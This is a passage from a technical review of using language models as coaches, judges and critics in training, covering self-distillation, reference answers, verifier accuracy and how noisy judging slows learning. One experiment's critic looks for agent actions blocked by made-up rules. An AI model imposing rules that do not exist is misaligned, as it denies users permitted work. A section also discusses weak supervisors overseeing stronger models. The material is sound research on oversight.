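By 2026, several groups were training models with a coach that differed from the actor only in what it saw. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The actor sees a mathematics problem and writes an answer. The coach is the same model with a worked solution in its prompt. It writes nothing, but reads the actor's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token itself. In the simplest version, the advantage of the nth token y_n is

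A_n = log p(y_n | problem, solution, y_<n) − log p(y_n | problem, y_<n)

where y_<n is the answer up to that point. A token gets a positive advantage if knowing the solution makes it more likely. The main version compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, with a cap on how much each can contribute, because differences in style otherwise swamped those in mathematics.

After the same number of training steps on Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD outperformed GRPO on every benchmark, even though its answers were limited to 1,024 tokens and GRPO's could run to about 16,000. GRPO used only a right-or-wrong reward, and within 100 steps more than half of its batches had no differences in reward to learn from.

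It is less clear how much of this comes from the privileged information, but the self-distillation scaling study found that a solution helps the coach. When continuing from failed attempts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a correct answer in 77 per cent of cases with the solution and 37 per cent without it. With an unrelated solution the figure was 32 per cent, so the improvement came from the solution's relevant content.

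The actor may learn far less from the coach's extra information. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with various references in the coach's prompt and, as a control, with none. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points without a reference and by 1.7 points when the coach saw the answer to a different problem. A polished solution raised it by 3.1 points, but the 1.3-point advantage over no reference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A full reasoning trace, on average more than nine times as long as the polished solution, raised accuracy by only 2.4 points.

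The coach could help without a reference because it ran in the model's reasoning mode while the actor answered directly. Much of the benefit apparently came from this difference. When the actor also wrote long chains of reasoning during training, the same references made its performance worse. So an experiment that gives the coach privileged information needs a control without it before any improvement can count as evidence for information asymmetry.

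Reference solutions can also do harm over longer training. *DemoPSD* (2026) summarises an analysis by Yang and colleagues in which the actor improves quickly, then begins to memorise links between questions and hidden answers. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that privileged information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution.

Error messages are a form of hindsight that requires very little prior information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) train on this kind of hindsight using Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). The coach is again a copy of the actor, but its prompt contains feedback on the attempt. In one example, the actor wrote a function that returned all numbers from 1 to n and then received the feedback "Don't include n," with no corrected code. With this feedback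 in its prompt, the model assigned a lower probability to the part of the code that set the end of the range and left most other probabilities about the same.

On 131 competitive programming problems, SDPO brought Qwen3-8B to 48.8 per cent, while GRPO brought it to 41.2 per cent. Part of the gain came from judging each token separately. But SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token advantages into one number per attempt, so the feedback itself also helped. They also varied what the coach saw. If the actor had solved the same problem in another attempt, that solution could go into the coach's prompt.

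| In the coach's prompt | Coach's accuracy before training (%) | Actor's accuracy after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program output, including errors | 32.5 | 39.9 |
| A successful attempt by the actor | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| Both | 42.5 | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the attempt under review | 39.3 | 44.5 |

When the coach was shown the program output along with a successful attempt, its accuracy on the problems hardly changed, but the actor ended up almost six points better. So a coach's accuracy was a poor guide to what the actor would learn from it, even with the same underlying model. Also showing the coach the original attempt made things worse, apparently because the coach became too inclined to repeat that attempt.

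SDPO depends heavily on the model's ability to use the feedback. It beat GRPO by a wide margin with the larger Qwen3 models and slightly with the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. The small models received the same kind of error messages as the large ones but benefited less from them. At 0.6 billion parameters, mixing in GRPO's outcome-based advantages helped considerably. Hübotter and colleagues note that SDPO's advantages, unlike GRPO's, are biased estimates of expected reward. Because the actor and coach changed size together, the experiment doesn't show how a small coach would do with a large actor.

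### Faults that leave no trace

Error messages don't help a coach find a bug that doesn't crash the script. When MAPPA's Data Engineer silently lost its two new stroke variables, the script ran normally. MAPPA's scoring scale gives 8 or 9 to code that runs, saves all the required files and uses a sound method. The coach gave this code a 6 only because it understood the code, and hindsight played no part. A coach that relied on the log would probably give the buggy code an 8 or 9 every time, so averaging its scores would not correct the error.

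An example with invented numbers shows how such faults affect the value of a strong coach. Suppose that where the log would reveal a fault, both a strong and a weak coach have a Youden's index J of 0.9, meaning that they accept good actions far more often than bad ones. Where it would not, the strong coach has a J of 0.6 and the weak one 0.2. Let q be the share of decisions of this traceless kind, and assume that it is the same for good and bad actions. Then

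J_strong = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.6q = 0.9 − 0.3q

J_weak = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q

and the strong coach's lead is 0.4q.

| Share of traceless decisions | Strong coach | Weak coach | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The weak coach is nearly as good as the strong one if one decision in ten is traceless, but substantially worse if half are. A test on tasks where most mistakes cause crashes could therefore make a weak coach look adequate when it would do badly on research or data analysis, where a flawed method often runs without crashing. The share of mistakes that are traceless may also grow during training, because an actor will probably stop making the mistakes that its coach reliably catches.

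Better logging can partly replace a stronger coach. A line of code that prints the column names before and after processing would have revealed the missing variables to anyone who compared the two lists. In the example, lowering q from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the weak coach's J from 0.55 to 0.725, almost as high as the strong coach's 0.75 without the extra logging.

A stronger coach may not help when the evidence is missing from everything it reads. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house and replied that its sources didn't include it. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also saw the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

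Kumar and colleagues at Hosho tested three judges on 1,100 claims, with and without the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of correct items it leaves alone, so J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Without the document, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587, or a J of 0.13 to 0.17. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795, or a J of 0.55 to 0.59. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini Flash, with almost no gain in accuracy in either condition.

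This strongly supports putting information before capability, though it doesn't hold everywhere. In a second test, the judges had to locate errors within longer answers. With the source, they scored between 0.336 and 0.476 on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are right. The choice of judge mattered more on this test once the evidence was available, but the best score without the source was only 0.217.

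The judges needed little of the source to find errors. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues showed one judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 per cent of the text. It kept 98 per cent of its ability to find errors, but raised somewhat more false alarms.

The coach can also know less than the actor. It may, for example, see a user's request but not the system instructions that the actor had to follow. Kumar and colleagues tested this with a model that revised its answers in response to a judge's comments. The answers met 84 per cent of their requirements before revision, and 70 per cent after one round of comments from a judge that saw only the answers. Telling the model to revise, with no comments, gave 87 per cent. When the judge saw the request but not the specific requirements on format and wording, its comments did nearly as much damage. The experiment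 involved no training, but a coach that penalises an actor for obeying instructions the coach can't see would cause the same problem in a training loop.

### When the coach has a reference answer

Of the four kinds of extra information, a reference answer seems most likely to make a weak coach good enough. Sun and colleagues found that strong and weak solvers judge about equally well when given the correct answer, but that finding came from problems with a definite answer. Many requests to language models have no single correct answer, and for those a reference is only an example of a good response.

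Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, studied tasks of this kind. They asked 11 judge models which of two responses was better and compared the models' choices with people's. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. The judges' average accuracy was 72.3 per cent with a basic prompt and 79.1 per cent with a reference and instructions on how to use it. Just adding a reference to an existing prompt gave 74.0 per cent.

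Smaller judges gained the most, but partly because the new prompt was better even without a reference. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Judge | Basic prompt | New prompt, no reference | New prompt with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 61.2 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 |

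The 70-billion-parameter Llama led the 8-billion-parameter one by 25.1 points with the basic prompt, 13.3 with the new prompt and 8.4 when the reference was added to the new prompt. Changing the prompt narrowed the gap more than adding the reference did.

These gains carried over to training. Shi and colleagues had two small models judge their own responses, then trained them on those preferences. Llama-3-8B scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval when it had judged with references from the larger DeepSeek-V3, and 67.5 when it had judged without them. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.0 with references and 65.1 without. When a purpose-built reward model was the coach instead, Llama scored 73.9 and Qwen 66.8. So a coach no stronger than its actor did about as well as a specialised one, although it relied on a stronger model for the references. All 60,000 references cost about $40, because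 the stronger model wrote only one answer per prompt and did not judge the actor's attempts.

A reference can also mislead. Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in news summaries. They gave it the original article, a correct summary written by a person, both, or neither. They ran a similar test on questions with one correct answer, using a passage of background knowledge as the source. The table gives the balanced accuracy, where guessing would score 0.5.

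| Judge sees | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

For news summaries, the reference was useless on its own and undid most of the benefit of giving the judge the article. The judge wrongly flagged 31 per cent of correct sentences when it had only the article, and 70 per cent when it also had the reference. Two good summaries of the same article can mention different facts, and the judge apparently treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. It may have relied on the reference when it had both because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the relevant passage in an article. For single-answer questions, where a correct response has to agree with the reference, the reference worked better than the source.

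Shi and colleagues' judges did benefit from references when comparing summaries, so summarisation alone does not explain the harm. The difference may come from the judge's task. When a judge compares two responses, both usually depart from the reference and the departures partly cancel, but a judge looking for faults in a single response may count any departure as one. The harmful result also comes from one judge and one set of articles, although repeat runs confirmed it. For a coach that scores single actions in open-ended work, as MAPPA's does, the result is a reason to supply the material the actor worked from before supplying a model answer.

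A coach also has to follow the reference answer when its own answer differs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers in four sets of questions with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade responses strictly against the reference. On science questions with a random substitute, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B's from 96.0 to 36.2. The judges often rejected responses that matched the reference exactly. Their accuracy hardly changed when the substitute matched their own answer, which shows that they could follow the procedure.

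Larger models were not reliably better at this, and some were worse than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning models did best. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the science questions, and Qwen3-30B lost 13.8 points in its reasoning version and 49.3 in its non-reasoning version. Prompting the judges to think step by step helped little. In training, the reference is usually right, so a coach that relies on its own answer instead does no harm when that answer is also right. The harm occurs on tasks the coach would have got wrong by itself, where it needed the reference.

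## Whether judging an action is easier than choosing one

Even a coach that sees only what its actor saw may have the easier job, because the actor may have to search through many options while the coach examines only one. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions to reach 83, but checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Similarly, a Sudoku solver may have to try and abandon many partial grids, but a judge of the finished grid only has to check that no digit repeats in any row, column or box.

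Judging an action saves less work when examining even one option is hard. Judging whether a chess player was right to sacrifice a queen requires working out the replies that could follow, which is much of the work of finding the move. Similarly, the right score for an agent's early decision, such as rewriting a module rather than patching it, depends on Q, the total reward the agent can expect afterwards, so the coach has to predict the rest of the job. If the actor weighed twenty options, the coach makes only one such prediction instead of twenty, but it is as hard as each of the actor's.

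Proofs are also hard to judge because a single bad step invalidates the whole proof, so the judge has to understand every step. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it only for a single input. Human experts noticed the problem, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, passed the step without mentioning it.

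### Four judging tasks

"Judging" can mean several things, and a model that does one of them well may do another badly.

| Task | Example with a bug fix | Where it occurs in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two actions | Patch A is better than patch B | Judges that produce preference pairs |
| Score one action alone | Patch A deserves a 6 | MAPPA's coach |
| Locate the error | The loop skips the last item | MAPPA's coach, when it traces a failure to an agent |
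| Say how to fix it | Extend the loop by one | Coaches that write guidance or corrections |

Comparing two actions is usually easier than scoring one, because the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what a score of 6 means. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, and every model gave 10 most often. They also ran knockout tournaments between answers, which force the judge to choose. Later rounds generally added less, because the remaining answers were increasingly those whose errors the judge had missed.

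MAPPA's coach has to score each action on its own. It explains an action's faults, but only the score is used in the training update. Li and colleagues leave corrected actions to future work. Because MAPPA normalises over the whole batch, the coach's scores also have to be comparable across tasks.

Locating an error is harder than noticing one. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, and experts labelled all 1,860 steps. The table gives the balanced accuracy of five judges in per cent. In the last column, the judge had to identify the first wrong step or correctly say that there was none.

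| Judge | Whole solution | Each step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 70.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.9 | 78.1 | 64.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83.9 | 75.2 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.6 | 65.3 | 45.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.1 | 56.0 | 26.5 |

The two gpt-oss models score equally well at judging whole solutions, but the larger one is 18 points better at finding the first error. A team that tested only verdicts on whole solutions would conclude that the small model could replace the large one. But part of the gap comes from how the question is asked. When Pandit and colleagues had the models label each step and took the first one marked wrong, the smaller model's score rose to 66.4 and the larger model's to 69.7. A coach that has to find the faulty action in a long run may therefore do better if it assesses every action in turn.

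Saying what is wrong with an output can be harder than judging it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to summarise texts, detect flawed summaries, write critiques and revise the summaries in response. In one example, a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique corrected the setting to a video game, and the revision specified Minecraft.

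To compare these abilities, researchers sampled two answers and kept the better one according to either the model's flaw detector or its critiques, with humans judging how serious each critique was. On summaries, the detector picked better answers than the critiques did. The models could apparently detect some poor summaries without being able to explain what was wrong with them, and this gap did not shrink as the models grew. The opposite held for addition and reading-comprehension questions. Revisions improved large models' answers but hardly improved those of small models.

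Small models have improved since 2022. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, an actor learned more from an 8-billion-parameter coach's written guidance than from its scores. But writing guidance and scoring remain separate skills, and a team should test a coach on the skill it will use.

### Measuring the gap

Song and colleagues gave the difference between producing and judging a formal definition, the generation-verification gap. One model writes many answers, another (or the same one) judges them, and the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this works out as

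gap = p · (1 − p) · J / A

where p is the share of answers that are correct, A is the share the judge accepts, and J is Youden's index. Suppose the actor is right 40 per cent of the time, and the judge accepts 80 per cent of its correct answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. Then J is 0.5, A is 0.5 and the gap is 0.24, so 64 per cent of the accepted answers are correct.

The gap is positive whenever J is positive. A positive gap therefore shows that the judge's verdicts carry information, which is what training needs, but not that judging is easier for the model than solving. The gap also shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, even if the judge stays equally good.

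Pandit and colleagues compare the two abilities more directly. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own solutions, and the models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. They conclude that judges may not need to be as powerful as the best problem solvers. However, this result is easy to achieve. If 60 per cent of the steps are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60 per cent of the time, so a model only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones to do better.

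Song and colleagues' own measurements show that an easily checked task doesn't guarantee a gap. They gave Qwen2 models 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8 per cent of them, and filtering its answers through its own judgments raised this by 17 points. Filtering made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter model. Checking a Sudoku grid is far easier than solving one, but a model still has to go through the rows, columns and boxes without losing track, and only the largest models could. On school mathematics, the smallest models also had no gap with nearly every judging method. All of these are base models from 2024 or earlier. A current 7-billion-parameter model would probably do better, but small models will still lack a gap on harder tasks.

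In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured the same quantity for 37 models on nine sets of problems. Judging helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with general and specialist knowledge, where confirming an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. It also helped less with matrix multiplication, where the judge mostly has to redo the calculation.

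Song and colleagues also found almost no gap on trivia questions. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, explain when a gap appears. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and tested them throughout. Every model learned to confirm facts before it could produce them, and in most the gap closed with further training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the old ones faster than the ability to confirm them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real data. They could neither produce nor confirm the most obscure figures, could confirm but not produce somewhat better-known ones, and could do both with the best known. So a coach might recognise the right function from a little-used software library without being able to name it.

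In the same experiments, after Davidson and colleagues changed the answer to a factual question, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one. A coach with this bias could keep rewarding an agent for calling a function that no longer exists.

### Where judging is the harder job

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that judges do worse than chance, on average, on hard reasoning problems in ordinary language. J is negative on these problems, so training on the judges' verdicts would favour wrong answers.

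Writing down the standard for a correct answer can be harder than applying it. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models' advantage in judging doesn't extend to listing all the answers a judge should accept. It also cites an experiment in which models were better at writing the expected results of software tests than at telling which ones were right.

In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to check solutions. Across all 36 configurations, the programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrong rejections in the records examined came from programs that rejected every solution for their task. So if a team has a model write tests instead of judging each action, the tests may reject good solutions that the model did not think of.

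### Errors that look right

A judge's accuracy also depends on whose work it is judging. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, judge answers by all 15. Most judges accepted most correct answers, whichever model had written them, but how often they rejected wrong answers depended heavily on the author. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model answered the same problems, so harder questions don't explain the difference. J can't exceed the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, so it was at most 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's.

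Weak models tend to contradict themselves or make visible slips. Strong ones may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing an orderly solution with a wrong result. This would be a problem for a coach even if it only ever judged one model, because training is supposed to make that model stronger. A coach that catches two thirds of the model's errors at the start of training may catch far fewer later on.

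A problem's difficulty mainly affects how well judges recognize correct answers. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. In 39.1 per cent of the wrong rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability to solve them. On hard ones, greater ability made little difference. Zhou and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o to filter mathematics answers. Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker judge, came close to GPT-4o on very easy problems, very hard problems, and answers by strong models, but in those cases neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. A weak coach may therefore match a strong one because both are nearly useless, and only a comparison with no coach can rule that out.

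Judges are also more likely to accept mistakes like their own. Lu and colleagues found that the more a judge's solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more of that model's wrong answers it accepted. Models gained least from judging their own work and most from judging that of a different model family. The newer reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, perhaps because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's answers but 1 to 2 per cent of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These findings weaken the case for using a copy of the actor as coach, unless the copy has extra information, such as an error message.

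Familiarity with machine-written text doesn't seem to make judging easier. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could detect faulty citations, and those generated by a language model were the hardest for all three judges, including GPT-5.1, which had written them.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, from weak to strong, as judges of olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, equivalent to J values of 0.53 and 0.75. When asked three times about the same proof, the smaller models changed their verdicts more often than the frontier ones, which is the extra scatter Li and colleagues predicted for weak coaches.

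But the smaller models also systematically accepted bad work, and unlike the scatter, this leniency would not average out. On average they accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models, whereas the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected correct ones. In a more extreme case, Pandit and colleagues found that the weakest judges approved almost every step.

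Naik and colleagues identify two common reasons that judges miss errors in proofs. Sometimes the judge repeats the proof's faulty reasoning and agrees with it, and sometimes it fills a gap in the proof without noticing that the gap was there. One of their prompts makes use of the second habit by telling the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Across twelve varied prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found almost all of a set of 140 errors at least once. The prompts also caused many false alarms, but the results show that some weak judges overlook errors they are able to find.

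### A small critic for a stronger actor

In *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a small open model can supervise a stronger proprietary one. Their actor was Claude Sonnet 4 and their main critic was Qwen3-8B. The critic saw the conversation so far and the actor's proposed action, but not the result of that action. Because the critic had no information the actor lacked, the experiment does better than MAPPA at isolating the benefit of judging an action over choosing one.

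The experiments used two benchmarks. In tau-bench, the actor is a customer-service agent for a shop or an airline, and it succeeds if the company's records end up exactly as they should. In UserBench, the actor plans a trip for a user who reveals their preferences gradually. The best option for each part of the trip earns 1, an acceptable one 0.8 and a wrong one 0.

When a customer wants to cancel a flight, for example, the actor proposes a cancellation command and the critic checks it against the airline's written policy. The critic approves the command or explains what is wrong, and the actor considers that comment before deciding on its final action. The critic reviews only actions that would change the records or, in UserBench, make a final recommendation. It looks for actions that break a rule or preference, and for cases where the actor has blocked something because of a rule that doesn't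 exist.

The results below are averages over five runs per task. The tau-bench figures are success rates in per cent, and the UserBench figures are scores out of 100.

| Critic | Retail | Airline | Tau-bench average | UserBench average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 50.4 | 60.0 | 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 | 49.2 | 61.0 | 34.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.2 | 52.8 | 62.5 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6 | 52.8 | 63.2 | 38.0 |
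| Qwen3-32B | 76.5 | 54.0 | 65.3 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 54.4 | 65.5 | 41.8 |

With the untrained Qwen3-8B as critic, the actor completed 29 more of the 825 tau-bench runs, 23 in retail and 6 in airline tasks. That is a gain of 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 2.3 points if the runs were independent, so the tau-bench result alone could be due to chance. But scores also rose at all three difficulty levels of UserBench, from 37.8 to 43.6 at the easiest and from 29.1 to 34.7 at the hardest. Together, the results are good evidence that a small critic can help a stronger actor.

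These results are weaker evidence that a small critic is better than a strong one. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst of the four untrained critics, and Jiang and colleagues infer that a model that is good at generating answers isn't necessarily a good supervisor. But Claude was also judging its own proposals, the arrangement Lu and colleagues found least useful. An equally strong model from another company might have beaten all the Qwen critics. Among the Qwen models, average results improved with size.

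To fine-tune the critic, Jiang and colleagues collected tasks on which the actor alone failed at least two of five attempts. They ran these tasks again with the critic and kept the successful runs in which it had objected to at least one action. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the critic's comments from those runs. The trained model matched the untrained 32-billion-parameter critic on tau-bench and outperformed it on UserBench. This method can't show whether a particular comment caused the success, so the training data probably included some useless comments, but the critic still improved.

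Jiang and colleagues' critic never trains the actor, which limits how far the result applies to coaching. A capable actor can ignore a bad comment, but a training algorithm acts on every score it receives. The actor, Claude Sonnet 4, also stayed the same throughout, so it could not learn which violations the critic tends to miss. The critic only had to check certain decisions against written policies or stated preferences, while MAPPA's coach has to score every action, including many that no rule covers.

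The critic's job was harder than a coach's in one respect, because the critic had to judge each action correctly, while a coach's random errors partly cancel over many scores. The experiment therefore supports using a small coach to check explicit rules, at least early in training, but provides little evidence about whether that coach could guide an actor through open-ended work.

### When the supervisor knows less

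In research on overseeing very capable models, the judge often has less information than the model it judges, the reverse of MAPPA. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who may know much less about the subject than they do, in the hope that judging the arguments is easier than answering the question. In weak-to-strong experiments, a strong model learns from the labels or verdicts of a weaker one, which usually has no error message or answer key to make up for its lack of skill. Song and colleagues considered using a small model to filter a larger one's answers. They found that this could save computation but did not always produce a positive gap.

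A success under these conditions would be stronger evidence for weak coaches than is needed to support MAPPA, because the supervisor would have succeeded without hindsight. A failure would be only weak evidence against MAPPA, because its coach can read the logs.

Saunders and colleagues tested a simpler form of help for the supervisor, critiques written by a model. They asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which other people had written to be misleading. Reviewers found the planted flaw in 27 per cent of cases on their own and in 45 per cent when they could read the critiques. The critiques did not make them noticeably more likely to report false problems.

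## How random scoring errors slow training

Li and colleagues predict that weaker coaches would give feedback with "higher variance". They mean scoring noise, which is how much a coach's scores would vary if it scored the same action many times. Theoretical work on reward models uses "variance" to mean reward spread, which is how far apart the coach's scores are for the different actions the actor is likely to take. Noise hinders training because it can make a good action look bad, while spread helps because it lets the training algorithm tell good actions from bad ones.

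Suppose an actor chooses equally often between two ways of fixing a bug. The coach's scores average 7 for the first and 5 for the second, and single scores are typically off by 2 points. The spread has a variance of 1, because each average lies one point from the overall mean of 6. The noise has a variance of 2² = 4. Together,

Var(scores) = spread + noise = 1 + 4 = 5

A log of the scores shows only the total variance. A coach with average scores of 8 and 4 and a noise variance of 1 would also produce a total of 5, and it would be a much better teacher. To separate the noise from the difference between the averages, a team has to have the coach score the same actions more than once.

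Algorithms such as GRPO and REINFORCE++ divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores, here √5 or about 2.2. This reduces the gap between the two fixes from 2 to 2/2.2, or about 0.9. Without noise, the standard deviation would be 1 and the gap would stay at 2. Noise therefore weakens the average update as well as making single updates erratic.

### From error rates to learning speed

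The effect is easiest to calculate for a coach that only accepts an action (a score of 1) or rejects it (0). In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) make this calculation for GRPO. They sort an actor's possible answers to a prompt into good and bad ones and track p, the share of its attempts that are bad.

Let the coach accept good actions at a rate g and bad ones at a rate b, so that Youden's index is J = g − b. The coach's average score is then q = g − Jp, and the standard deviation of its scores is

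σ(p) = √( q(1 − q) )

A good action has an average advantage of (g − q)/σ and a bad one (b − q)/σ. The difference between them, the advantage gap, is

(g − b)/σ(p) = J/σ(p)

Each update lowers the actor's log-odds of a bad attempt, ln(p/(1 − p)), by an amount proportional to this gap times p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is there because the algorithm needs both good and bad attempts to compare. A second p(1 − p) comes from converting log-odds back into a share, since a shift in log-odds barely moves a share that is close to 0 or 1. The result is the learning equation

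dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where dp/dt is the change in the share of bad attempts per training step and η is the learning rate. The last factor is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. An actor therefore learns most from tasks it gets right about half the time and nothing from tasks it always fails.

All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, bad attempts become steadily rarer. If it is zero, the actor drifts without improving. If it is negative, bad attempts become dominant. Rad and colleagues answer the question in their title by concluding that, as long as J is positive, its size affects only how long training takes.

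This result assumes that the coach's errors are random, meaning the chance of an error depends only on whether the action is good or bad, not on its length, wording or subject. It also assumes that the error rates are fixed, although they can change as the actor learns.

### A strong coach and a weak one

A strong coach that accepts 95 per cent of good actions and 5 per cent of bad ones would have a J value of 0.90, while a weak coach that accepts 75 per cent of good actions and 35 per cent of bad ones would have a J value of 0.40. The six models that Naik and colleagues tested on olympiad proofs had J values from 0.53 to 0.75.

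When half of the actor's attempts are bad, the strong coach's scores average 0.5 with a σ of 0.5, so the advantage gap is 0.90/0.5 = 1.8. The weak coach's scores average 0.55 with a σ of 0.497, so its gap is 0.80. The actor learns about 2.2 times faster from the strong coach, though this ratio depends on how good the actor already is.

| Share of bad attempts | Gap, strong coach | Gap, weak coach | Ratio |
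|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 0.82 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 0.88 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 3.82 | 0.92 | 4.2 |
| Close to 0 | 4.13 | 0.92 | 4.5 |

In the late phase of training, almost every attempt is good and σ settles at σ₀ = √(g(1 − g)), the standard deviation of the coach's verdicts on good actions. The share of bad attempts then falls as

p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt)

σ₀/J is 0.24 for the strong coach and 1.08 for the weak one, so training with the weak coach takes about 4.5 times as many steps to reach the same p. By this stage nearly every rejection is a mistake. The weak coach rejects one in four good actions, compared with one in twenty for the strong coach.

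According to a numerical solution of the equation, reducing bad attempts from 50 to 10 per cent takes about 2.5 times as many steps with the weak coach as with the strong one, and reducing them from 10 to 1 per cent takes almost four times as many. A team that measures the slowdown in a short trial run will probably underestimate it.

With a perfect coach, σ₀ is zero and p falls as 4/(η²t²), faster than with any coach that sometimes rejects good work. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. If the coach makes both kinds of error equally often, this estimate is right when half of the attempts are bad, but it understates the slowdown later in training.

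The equation describes the average change, but actual updates vary around it because each uses only a few attempts. We can estimate the gap between a coach's scores for good and bad actions from pairs containing one of each. Getting a standard error of a quarter of that gap takes 2 pairs with the strong coach and about 42 with the weak one. Training can work with less reliable updates because their errors partly cancel, but only if each step is small enough for later ones to correct it.

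### Noise in summed rewards

MAPPA's return-to-go adds an action's later scores to its own, and the noise adds up along with them. If single scores have independent errors with variance s², and an agent has n turns left including the current one, the noise in the sum has variance

Var(noise in the sum) = n · s²

With five turns left, training credits the first action with the sum of five scores, so the noise variance is five times that of one score. If a single score is typically off by 2 points, the sum is typically off by 2√5, or about 4.5 points.

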